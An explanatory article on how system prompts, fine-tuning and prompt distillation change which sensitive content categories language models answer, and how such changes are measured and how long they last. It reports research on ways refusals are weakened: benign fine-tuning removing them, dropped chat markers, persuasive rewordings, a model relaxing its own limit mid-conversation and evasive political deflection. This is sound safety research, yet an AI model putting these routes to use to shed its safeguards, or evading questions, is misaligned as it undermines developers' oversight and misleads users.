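# Fine-tuning and prompting as ways to change which content a language model will engage with, and how long each change lasts

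## How prompts and training change what a model will discuss

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies train these models on very large amounts of writing, then train them again to hold conversations. In the second stage, they also determine which subjects the chatbot will discuss. Most chatbots will explain a tax form and many will refuse to write a death threat, but they differ considerably on erotic fiction, drug use and the politics of particular countries. Each of these kinds of subject matter is a content category. A model engages with a category to the extent that it answers the substance of requests in it, rather than refusing, changing the subject or replying vaguely.

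Whoever runs a model can change what it will discuss by giving it written instructions, and whoever can train the model can do so by altering the model itself. The two methods differ in the resources they require, how much they affect the model's handling of other categories of content, and how long the change lasts.

### Instructions and weights

Given a request, a chat model assigns a probability to every possible response, and the software around it samples one. This probability is usually written p_θ(y | s, x), where y is the response, s is the system prompt and x is the request. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business deploying the model, places before the conversation. θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns text into predictions. In a conversation of several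 turns, x includes everything both sides have written so far.

The probability of refusing is then a sum over all the responses that count as refusals:

P(refuse | s, x) = Σ p_θ(y | s, x), for every y in the set R of refusals.

Someone has to decide what belongs in R, and much of the trouble with measurement starts there.

A prompt changes the text a model reads and leaves its weights unchanged, so the effect ends when the instructions are no longer in that text. A company can, however, put the same instructions at the start of every conversation it hosts. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that a new model handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and largely addressed this by updating the system prompt on claude.ai. Customers who use the same model through the API without that prompt do not get the correction.

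Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, changes the model's parameters, θ. It therefore affects every conversation, whatever the prompt, including conversations on subjects that nobody considered when choosing the data.

### The basic training methods

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect requests with example responses and adjust the model's weights, θ, to make those responses more probable. The model gets examples of what to do but no direct signal about what to avoid. A variant called context distillation moves the content of a prompt into the weights. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI placed a written safety policy in front of each request and recorded the model's reasoning and answer. They then trained the model to produce the same output from the request alone.

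Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of a frozen copy of the starting model.

Reinforcement learning needs no example responses because the model generates its own. A grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Yuan's team ran this stage after SFT. Their reward was a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a response with a safety score of zero received no reward, however helpful it was.

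Training a model to maximise a reward can change its behaviour a lot, so trainers often reduce the reward by a penalty based on KL divergence. For a new distribution p and an old one q, this is Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)], the average log-ratio between the two on text that the new model produces. It is zero when the distributions match and grows as they differ more. DPO's formula includes a penalty of this kind, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

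LoRA limits which numbers change during fine-tuning, and it works with any of the methods above. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA keeps them all fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. At a typical small setting, the two matrices have about 65,000 entries in total. This lets people with one graphics card fine-tune a model.

### A worked example

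The effects of a prompt and a round of training are hard to compare in percentages, because an influence that changes the refusal rate a lot at 50% barely changes it at 98%. Log-odds avoid this problem. If P is the probability of refusing, the log-odds are ln[P/(1 − P)], which is 0 when P is 50%, positive when the model refuses more often than not, and negative when it answers more often than not.

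Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's log-odds of refusing a borderline request are +2. A safety prompt adds 2, and fine-tuning on unrelated conversations subtracts 5.

| Model | Safety prompt | Log-odds of refusing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | +2 | 88% |
| Original | yes | +4 | 98% |
| Fine-tuned | no | −3 | 5% |
| Fine-tuned | yes | −1 | 27% |

The prompt raises the log-odds of refusal by 2 in both models, so it is equally effective before and after fine-tuning, even though it adds 10 percentage points to the original model's refusal rate and 22 to the fine-tuned model's. Returning the fine-tuned model to the original 88% refusal rate would take a prompt that raises the log-odds by 5.

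Real effects may not add this neatly. The closest evidence comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025), which combined example exchanges in the prompt with activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal signals as it runs. The two influences did add up in log-odds, and a statistical model built on that assumption predicted held-out behaviour with a correlation of 0.98. It also accounted for cases where a few more examples suddenly changed a model's behaviour. But the experiments used models of seven to nine billion weights and mostly yes-or-no questions about personality, and they did not test fine-tuning. Evidence on combining fine-tuning with prompting comes from experiments in which researchers put a safety prompt in front of a model they had already fine-tuned.

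### Measuring engagement by category

Researchers usually measure engagement by sending a model a fixed list of requests and calculating the share it refuses, called the refusal rate. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built *SORRY-Bench*, a widely used list, because ten earlier test sets had many questions on a few subjects, such as fraud, and far fewer on others, such as self-harm. The latest release, SORRY-Bench (March 2025), has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, plus 8,800 variants made by rewording each request in 20 ways (slang, misspellings, other languages, ciphers and so on). The original had 450 requests in 45 categories, but the maintainers dropped "Impersonation" because its definition was ambiguous and most models more or less complied with such requests. Both versions remain in circulation, so two published scores may be based on slightly different questions.

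Xie's team tested 56 models, all of them now old. On average, the models fulfilled only 9 to 11% of requests about harassment, sexual crimes and crimes involving children, compared with 74 to 80% of requests for legal advice and for promoting religious or ethical beliefs. An overall rate hides such differences. GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of all requests, but it answered most requests for advice on adult topics, which earlier GPT models had mostly declined, and refused every request to write explicit sexual content, in line with rules OpenAI had published in May 2024. Each category has only ten requests, so a single changed answer moves its score by ten points, and small differences in category scores mean little.

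In the same experiments, a system prompt stressing safety as well as helpfulness cut fulfilment by 8 to 16 percentage points in five models. In log-odds of the overall rates, the drop was about 0.6 for Gemma-7b and about 2 for Llama-2-7b, so the effect of a given prompt varies from model to model. Surprisingly, a prompt that mentioned only helpfulness also lowered fulfilment in all five, and halved it in Llama-3-8b (from 22% to 11%).

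A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so over-refusal (declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one) needs its own test. XSTest has 450 prompts, including harmless questions that sound alarming, like how to kill a computer process. Stanford AIMS's *OR-Bench* page describes a larger test of about 80,000 prompts, which pairs harmless but sensitive requests with toxic ones, so a model cannot do well on both by always answering or always declining.

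### Who decides what counts as a refusal

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists the three usual alternatives to reading thousands of replies by hand: searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", running a small classifier trained to spot refusals, and asking a general language model to judge the replies.

Phrase search takes very little compute but isn't very accurate. Xie and colleagues measured how well detectors agreed with more than 7,000 human labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 on their scale when two raters always match. Phrase search scored 37, GPT-4o as a judge scored 79, and a small Mistral model fine-tuned on some of the human labels scored 81.

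On other material, phrase search looks fairly accurate. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it matched human labels on 90.0% of replies to XSTest, and that a classifier called WildGuard matched on 96.3%. Those figures leave out the roughly 11% of replies on which the human annotators disagreed, mostly cases of partial help. With these included, WildGuard's agreement drops to 89.5%. On SORRY-Bench, where many replies answer reworded or enciphered requests, WildGuard had a kappa of only 61. A detector's good score on one test is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

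Training can change the detector's error as well as the model's behaviour, which is a more serious problem for studies of fine-tuning. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports over-refusal rates for versions of Google's Gemma, measured with both phrase search and LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier. LlamaGuard-3 usually gave the lower rate on fine-tuned versions. On the base model, which had not yet learned a chatbot's stock phrases, it gave the higher rate, 3.2% compared with 0.4% for phrase search. Part of an apparent rise in refusals after training may therefore be a change in wording.

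Measures of refusal disagree most clearly on evasive replies. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) found that Chinese models responded to sensitive political questions with deflection, missing facts and official-sounding narratives instead of plain refusals. In one reply, Qwen3-Next-80B wrote about the government's encouragement of a healthy internet and the liveliness of public discourse. Phrase search scores that reply as engagement because it contains no apology or "I cannot". SORRY-Bench would class it as a refusal, because it counts a reply as fulfilment only if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request. A model that moved from open refusals to evasions of this sort could therefore appear, under phrase search, to have become more willing to engage.

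The stricter rule can also mislead, because it counts nonsense as refusal. Most models in Xie's experiments seemed far more cautious when requests were in cipher, but only because they could not read them. Adding a third label helps only if the scoring handles it carefully. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a judge marks replies as comply, refuse or ambiguous, and ambiguous replies stay in the total without counting toward either harmful compliance or refusal of benign requests. A model that dodged every question would therefore get the best possible score, zero on both measures.

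Developers have partly moved away from counting refusals. Yuan and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, which fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused a blunter request for the same information. Their later training method rewards partial answers, general guidance and redirection, and they grade outputs for safety and then, only if they are safe, for helpfulness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, similarly reports the share of harmful requests, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, for which the response did not facilitate the harm. That share was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% with the one used on claude.ai. Over-refusal rose slightly with the prompt, from 0% to 0.34%, and it also rose in three other Claude models tested both ways. Most of the shortfall against the preceding model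 came from requests about illegal substances. The model tended to decline the explicit question and then supply related practical detail, so a phrase search would have recorded many of those replies as refusals.

### How far scores move by themselves

A safety score can vary even when the test and the judge stay the same. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues examined how much in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (June 2025). They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on public collections of ordinary questions and answers, leaving out anything about safety. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds (arbitrary numbers that determine a run's random choices and aren't expected to matter) and saved the model at five points during each run. Each of the resulting 150 versions answered the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench.

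Fine-tuning on the ordinary answers raised the share of fulfilled requests in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the random seed. In the most extreme case, one recipe applied to one Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a gap of about 40 requests out of 440. That gap is as large as some of the effects that Xie's team measured for a safety prompt. A researcher who trained one model with the prompt and one without could mistake chance variation for an effect of the prompt, or miss a real effect.

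Sampling adds to this. Temperature controls how much chance enters when software draws a response, and at zero the model always takes its most likely next fragment. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased the average score of the Llama versions and made no visible difference to the Mistral ones, but the ranges overlapped so much that a single pair of Llama runs could have shown a decrease. Repeated tests of one model also varied more after fine-tuning than before. This fits with Xie and colleagues' finding that three repeat runs gave nearly the same scores in 26 open models tested as released.

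When Fraser's team replaced the answers in the training data with answers that the Llama model had itself written, the damage to safety was much smaller. This means the damage came mostly from the new content or its format, and much less from the mechanics of fine-tuning. The team also checked how offensive the replies were when models complied, which a refusal rate does not measure. When asked for insults to use on a relative, one fine-tuned model produced a harmless remark about the economy and another produced a list of slurs. The judge marked both as fulfilling the request.

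The team tried OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as well, through the company's fine-tuning service, and there the score fell. They suspect added safeguards, since the service's log showed a safety check before it released the model. Outsiders cannot separate such safeguards from the effect of the training. (Partway through, OpenAI flagged their account for "Political Campaigning", almost certainly because of the benchmark's own questions, and they had to drop ten of them.)

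### Four tests of durability

A change in what a model will engage with may look the same at first whether it comes from the prompt, s, or the weights, θ. Differences appear when something challenges the change. Durability has at least four aspects, which need separate tests because a change can pass one and fail another.

Someone can instruct the model, in the system prompt or the request, to do the opposite of what a change was meant to achieve. A change made by prompt is vulnerable to this because both instructions are text in the prompt, and the model has to weigh one against the other. A change in the weights still influences the model when the prompt opposes it. In the invented example, the fine-tuned model answered 73% of the time even with the safety prompt in place. Arguments can have some of the same effect as instructions. When Xie's team reworded requests to include appeals to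 logic, evidence or authority, fulfilment rose in nearly every model they tried, by as much as 66 points.

In a long conversation, a change made by prompting can fade even if nobody tries to undo it. As the conversation grows, the original instructions become a small part of what the model reads, and its behaviour may drift. Anthropic tests for this by having one Claude model play a user with a written persona, goals and tactics, and then grading whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Its reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the same conversation, which a single-question test would not have caught.

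Developers keep updating models, which changes the weights again. The text of a system prompt stays the same after an update, but the new weights may respond to it differently. A fine-tuned change may fade. Average scores are a poor guide to these effects. In *SURE*, Han, Jung and Lee point out that an update can raise the overall safety score while bringing back failures that an earlier version had suppressed. They propose comparing the old and new versions on each request in a fixed test set before release.

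*Technical changes at deployment.* An operator may run a model with a different software setup from the one its developer tested, for example by changing the temperature, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory, or omitting the hidden markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. Omitting those markers raised Llama-2-7b's fulfilment of SORRY-Bench requests from 14% to 44%, even though the wording of the requests stayed the same. The two Llama-3 models that Xie and colleagues tested showed no increase.

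## Two experiments of 2021: eighty training texts and one long prompt

In 2021, OpenAI and Anthropic published the first careful attempts to change how a large language model handles sensitive subjects. OpenAI used fine-tuning, and Anthropic began with a prompt. Their models had been trained only to continue text, not to refuse requests, so their answers to questions about suicide or election fraud followed the patterns of similar writing on the internet. Both teams therefore measured the qualities of the answers, and neither reported a refusal rate.

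### Eighty texts

OpenAI's project grew out of work for a customer who wanted respectful output from GPT-3, then the company's main language model. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, chose eight categories of sensitive content and wrote a position on each. For example, the model should not diagnose illness or prescribe treatment, should be nonpartisan on politics unless human rights or the law were at stake, and should treat standards of beauty and likeability as subjective. The researchers drew largely on American and international human rights law, and acknowledged that the positions reflected one culture's view.

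They then assembled 80 questions with answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy (one asked why San Francisco doesn't build more housing). After testing a model trained on those, the researchers added ten questions in categories where it had done badly. A professional writer wrote the answers, working from outlines for the last ten. One question asked how to cover a scar left by a spouse's blow, and the answer addressed the person's safety and gave a domestic violence hotline number. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers herself, and the resulting model wrote noticeably worse.

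OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) puts the 80 texts at about 120 kilobytes, compared with 570 gigabytes for GPT-3's original training data. That is roughly one part in 4.75 million, or 0.00002%. (The announcement printed 0.000000211%, which is the fraction with a percent sign added.)

Good prose of any kind might improve a model's output, so Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, matched for length. The comparison can show that good writing alone is not enough. But the control passages were not answers to questions, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the positions taken in the training texts from the effect of practice at giving direct, measured answers.

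The test had 40 questions, five in each category, and only six of them resembled a training question. Each model answered every question three times. Three people, who did not know which model had written an answer, rated how well it matched the position on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for the largest model, which had 175 billion weights:

| Category | Before fine-tuning | After | Change |
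|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | +1.80 |
| Physical and mental health | 3.20 | 4.56 | +1.36 |
| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 | +1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | +1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | +1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threats, including self-harm | 2.86 | 3.93 | +1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | +0.42 |
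| Terrorism, including white supremacy | 3.26 | 3.47 | +0.21 |

Averaged over the eight categories, the rating rose from 2.88 to 3.92, a large change for so little text. The differences between categories may partly reflect which topics the ten targeted questions covered. Solaiman and Dennison published five of the questions, about infidelity, a violent spouse, likeability, a shouting boss and beauty. None of those five concerned terrorism or sexual consent, where ratings rose least. Chance may also explain some of the differences, since each category's score is based on only 15 answers.

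The answers show both the improvement and its limits. When asked how to treat cancer, the original model attacked oncologists' training and recommended a diet of meat, fat and sugar. The fine-tuned model advised seeing a doctor and listed the standard treatments. Responding to a child's account of sexual abuse by a teacher, the fine-tuned model correctly identified grooming and suggested telling the police, but it also told the child to be grateful for having a choice.

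An automated scorer, the Perspective API, estimated how likely a reader was to find each answer toxic. At the largest size, the original model's answers scored as the most toxic, the fine-tuned model's as the least, and the control model's in between. Human ratings of the fine-tuned models rose with size across eight models, the smallest with 125 million weights. Solaiman and Dennison inferred that larger models would need fewer examples to change as much. They did not test this, since they used the same 80 texts for every fine-tuned model.

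The effect was less consistent outside the question-and-answer format. When the researchers had models complete sentences about religious and racial groups, derogatory words became less common among the words most associated with each group, but two of the smaller fine-tuned models still linked Muslims with terrorism. General ability barely changed. On 18 tests of arithmetic, language and trivia, the largest fine-tuned model did worse on 11, better on six and the same on one. Its biggest loss was 2.1 percentage points, on adding six-digit numbers.

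### One long prompt

Solaiman and Dennison wondered whether their examples would have worked equally well in a prompt. They couldn't test this because the 80 texts would not fit in GPT-3's context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

Six months later, Askell, Bai and colleagues tried a smaller set of examples on Anthropic's own models, which had 13 million to 52 billion weights (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). Their prompt contained 14 invented conversations, totaling about 4,600 words, between a person and an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written it without much polish before the team built any tests. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation.

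The prompt nevertheless changed how the models handled harmful content. The team wrote about 200 test items, each a request with a better and a worse reply, divided among helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous group. With the prompt, models favoured the better reply more often, including on harmlessness, and large models did better than small ones. This is probably because a description of a considerate assistant implies a good deal about what one would decline to do, and larger models are better at inferring it. But the test only compares the probabilities of two prewritten replies, so it doesn't show what a model would write on its own.

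Models read text as tokens, fragments that are often shorter than a word. The prompt used roughly 6,700 of the 8,192 tokens these models could read at a time, or about four-fifths of the limit.

### Training the prompt into the weights

Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would free that space, but it would not have the same effect as prompting. Askell and colleagues illustrated the difference with a list of the numbers 1 to 63. A model given the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on the list learns that lists of numbers are common and does not predict that its next text will start at 64.

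They wanted a model that behaves, with no prompt, as the original behaves with it. Let p₀ be the original model, s the prompt and p_θ the new model, or student. For any text X, the aim is that p_θ(X) should equal p₀(X | s). KL divergence measures the shortfall:

L(θ) = Σ p₀(X | s) log[p₀(X | s) / p_θ(X)], summed over all texts X.

Nobody can sum over all texts. But the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so the logarithm turns the formula into a sum of smaller divergences, one per position. At a position where the text so far is h and v stands for a possible next token, the loss is

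Σ p₀(v | s, h) log p₀(v | s, h) − Σ p₀(v | s, h) log p_θ(v | h), where both sums run over all tokens v.

The first sum doesn't contain θ, so training can reduce the loss only through the second. The second sum is the usual loss for training a language model, except that the target is the full set of probabilities the prompted model assigns to the next token, rather than the single token that came next in the text.

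As an invented example, suppose only two continuations are possible, one polite and one rude. The prompted model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the student gives them 50% each. The loss is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. Training raises the student's score for the polite continuation in proportion to the 0.3 gap between the two models' probabilities, and lowers its score for the rude one by the same amount. The loss reaches zero when the student also gives 80% and 20%. This is the original form of context distillation. The OpenAI version described earlier, which trains on answers written by the prompted model, approximates it with fewer resources because it doesn't require a record of the probabilities.

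The formula strictly requires text generated by the prompted model, but Askell's team used existing text, half from general training data and half from Stack Exchange questions and answers. They ran the prompted 52-billion-weight model over this text, stored its 50 most probable tokens at each position, and grouped the rest as a 51st option. They trained student models of every size on these records, so the smaller ones learned to imitate a larger model as well as to absorb the prompt.

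A student trained this way never trains on text it generated itself, although it has to continue such text once in use. To address this, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, had the student write the responses and reversed the two distributions in the formula. In tests of classifying harmful content, this raised accuracy by one to two and a half percentage points in two models and made no real difference in a third. The benefit was clearer on other content. After distilling a safety prompt, a model trained by the newer method scored about four points higher on medical questions than one trained by the older method.

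### How the prompt and the distilled model compared

The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many but not all of Askell's tests. It also did better than a model fine-tuned directly on the 14 conversations, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers put two short example conversations before the test questions. Direct fine-tuning had apparently taught much of the same behaviour, but the model needed a cue to show it.

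To measure toxicity, the team had models complete 1,000 sentence openings, half of them already toxic, and scored the completions automatically. Without intervention, larger models wrote more toxic text. The prompt and distillation reduced toxicity by similar amounts, and on the toxic openings the reduction grew with model size. However, only the prompted and distilled models received an explicit request for a non-toxic completion, which may account for some of the reduction.

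In head-to-head conversations, contractors slightly preferred the fully prompted model to the distilled one, choosing it about 53% of the time. When the prompt had only one example conversation, they preferred the resulting model to the fully prompted one in 44% of comparisons at 13 billion weights and 47% at 52 billion. The contractors barely distinguished between the two largest models either, so they may have missed real differences.

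On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt and distillation each lowered scores slightly at all sizes, and changing the passages' formatting lowered them much more. Distillation's main advantage was that it freed four-fifths of the context window for the user.

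### What neither experiment tested

Both teams showed a change but did little to test how long it would last. Solaiman and Dennison asked isolated questions in English, and OpenAI listed robustness to real users' requests as an open problem. Nobody gave the fine-tuned models contrary instructions or trained them further on something else. Askell's contractors held conversations of several turns, but the full prompt left space for only about 1,500 tokens, perhaps a thousand words, so a long conversation could not have fit.

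In Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), people deliberately tried to provoke harmful output, and the 14-conversation prompt protected against this no discernibly better than a prompt with one conversation. The researchers called this surprising, given the earlier toxicity results. Among models trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, however, larger models were harder to provoke.

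In 2025 and 2026, developers were using prompt distillation for more than safety policies, and some methods of character training began with it. Thinking Machines' *Prompt Distillation*, a tutorial for developers, presents it as a way to avoid processing a long system prompt with every request. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, inserted short hints at points where its Composer 2.5 model could have done better, then trained the model to behave without the hints as it had with them.

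For these uses, it matters whether the trained behaviour lasts when an operator puts the original prompt back, which the 2021 work did not address. The distillation loss controls the student's behaviour without the prompt, p_θ(v | h), but places no condition on its behaviour with the prompt, p_θ(v | s, h). In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 combinations of models and tasks, using the newer method in which the student writes its own responses. The tasks were games, mathematics, medical questions and classifying harmful content, so the results concern accuracy and not willingness to answer. In eight of the 14 combinations, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones. Adding a penalty for any difference between the student's outputs with and without the prompt made these reversals less common in 12 combinations, and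 the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points.

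## Ordinary conversational fine-tuning and the loss of refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that chat models lost some of their refusals after fine-tuning on data that contained no harmful material. The version of GPT-3 that OpenAI adjusted with 80 texts had no refusals that fine-tuning could remove, but by 2023 Meta had trained Llama-2-7b-Chat to decline harmful requests, and OpenAI had done the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both companies let customers fine-tune these models for their own products. A company building a school tutor would have no reason to put harmful material in its training data, and might well assume that the refusals would stay as they were.

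### The 2023 finding

The researchers fine-tuned the two models on harmless public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly pair general instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct trains a model to discuss images. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5. A reply that helped only a little could score 2 or 3, so this rate understates how often a model engaged.

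| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the rate of fully harmful answers by more percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in Llama. In log-odds, Llama's rate rose about twice as much (4.2 compared with 2.1), but the comparison is rough because Llama's starting rate of 0.3% is a single reply out of 330. Both models still avoided fully harmful answers most of the time. Qi and colleagues also trained models on deliberately harmful examples, which removed far more of the refusals.

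Refusals weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories, in both models and with every dataset. The original safety training may have covered those subjects thinly, or the pretraining data may have contained more about them, but the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 330 requests. After they trained all the weights on a small sample of Alpaca, the share of unsafe replies rose from 6% to 75% in Llama and from 7% to 64% in Qwen. These figures need some care because the training also made the models worse in general. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55%, and with a larger sample it fell to 28%, only slightly better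 than guessing. Refusals declined more than knowledge did, but a company that did even basic testing would have noticed the damage.

Comparing such studies is difficult because, as Fraser and colleagues point out, researchers usually run each experiment once and use different judges.

### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. One is forgetting. When a neural network learns a new task, it can lose the ability to do an older one that the new data doesn't cover. The other is a conflict between helpfulness and caution. Every example in a collection like Alpaca shows a request followed by an answer, so the model may learn to answer any request.

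A later explanation concerns the first few words of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety-trained models differ from their untrained versions mainly at the start of a response, and that the difference fades as the text goes on. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives this from the way training works. Supervised training adjusts a reply token by token, raising the score of each correct token in proportion to the gap between its current probability and 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that an untrained model has a 2% chance of opening its reply to a harmful request with "I can't". The gap is 0.98, so training raises its score sharply. But after "I can't", even the untrained model might give 95% to "help with that", which leaves a gap of only 0.05, so training changes almost nothing there. The paper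 shows that later updates follow the same pattern, for DPO as well as for supervised training. The model learns to start a refusal, but its ability to continue a harmful answer already begun stays much as it was. Fine-tuning then only has to change the opening, and every reply in an ordinary instruction dataset opens by starting the task, which is the opposite of what the safety training taught.

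The experiments by Guo and colleagues favour this account over forgetting, at least in its strong form. When they decoded the model's internal signals layer by layer, the refusal signal was still present after fine-tuning, but a compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. They also copied the final layer's state at the first position of the reply from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This second result is weaker evidence, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next token.

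The recovery tests are better evidence. Some used versions of Llama that had received extra refusal training beforehand. Forcing the damaged model to begin with an apology cut unsafe replies from 60% to 2% in the version with the most extra training, and from 86% to 35% in the version with the least. Retraining on ten examples of refusals brought the rate to 0% in both model families. A model that had lost the ability to refuse would presumably need more retraining than that. However, the version with the least extra training still often apologised and then gave the harmful answer, so the opening words do not fully determine whether a model refuses.

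Constant compliance in the training data can't be the whole explanation either. In the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, the answers Llama wrote itself presumably complied as consistently as the originals, yet training on them did much less damage. The damage seems to depend a good deal on how far the training text departs from the model's own way of writing.

Some researchers attribute the loss of refusals to a minority of unusual examples whose effect on the weights directly opposes the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the examples that conflicted least. Afterwards, 53% of Llama's replies were unsafe, compared with 76% after training on a random sample, so selection helped but left most of the damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible causes that are compatible with this one and with each other, including the dependence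 of refusals on a small fraction of the weights and a tendency of models to revert towards their original training text.

### Which harmless data does the damage

The type of dataset makes a large difference, and some datasets do no visible harm. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, fine-tuned three open models on four harmless collections and then asked each one 5,000 direct harmful questions. These are the percentages of unsafe replies:

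| Training data | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Singapore culture | 4.1 | 21.7 | 4.4 |
| Python code | 4.3 | 29.8 | 3.2 |
| Science and engineering | 3.7 | 46.7 | 5.6 |
| Medical questions | 15.3 | 41.2 | 11.1 |

On plain requests, Llama-3 and Qwen2 kept nearly all their refusals after fine-tuning on three of the four datasets, while Mistral, which started out the least cautious, became less safe with every one. But on a second set of 5,000 questions, worded to get around refusals, Llama-3's unsafe replies rose from 36.7% to 57.3% after the science data, 73.4% after the code and 95.8% after the medical questions. Only the Singapore data lowered the rate, to 29.0%.

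Li and colleagues looked for what made the Singapore data harmless and noticed that its answers used tidy Markdown lists. They had a language model rewrite the answers in the other datasets in that style, and in most cases the fine-tuned models became safer. With the rewritten science data, Llama-3's rate on the adversarial questions was 32.2%, lower than before any fine-tuning. The researchers credit the format, but the model that rewrote the answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has had safety training and is closely related to one of the models under test. Fraser's results suggest that replacing human or foreign text with text from such a model would have helped regardless of format.

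Thousands of the Singapore answers also contained phrases such as "as an AI", usually to warn that the information might be out of date. Removing these phrases from a plainly formatted version of the dataset raised unsafe replies to direct questions from 3.1% to 39.3% in Llama-3 and from 24.0% to 38.0% in Mistral, but only from 4.3% to 5.8% in Qwen2. Li's team thinks the phrases cue the identity under which a model learned to refuse. A simpler reading is that they are small examples of caution in a dataset whose answers otherwise always comply.

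The medical dataset, by contrast, told the model to act as a medical professional. Dropping that instruction lowered Llama-3's rate on the adversarial questions from 95.8% to 77.3%, but changed little in the other two models. Dialogue written for fictional characters can also weaken refusals.

### Repairing the damage with a prompt

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that a safety reminder in the system prompt can restore refusals after fine-tuning, provided the reminder was absent during training. This fits the idea that fine-tuning leaves the ability to refuse mostly intact.

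That condition departs from the normal practice of training a model with the same prompt it will have in use. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on school mathematics problems, with and without Meta's recommended safety prompt, and tested each version with and without it. The test had 400 direct harmful requests in four categories where fine-tuning tends to do the most damage. The table gives the percentage of replies with the worst harmfulness score, averaged over three training runs for the fine-tuned models.

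| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Used without safety prompt | Used with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned without safety prompt | 11.00 | 1.08 |
| Fine-tuned with safety prompt | 6.83 | 18.08 |

The best arrangement for a deployed product was to train the model without the prompt and add the prompt afterwards. The model then solved 30.0% of the mathematics problems, slightly less than the 33.5% it solved when the prompt was present throughout. The original model solved 20.3% without the prompt.

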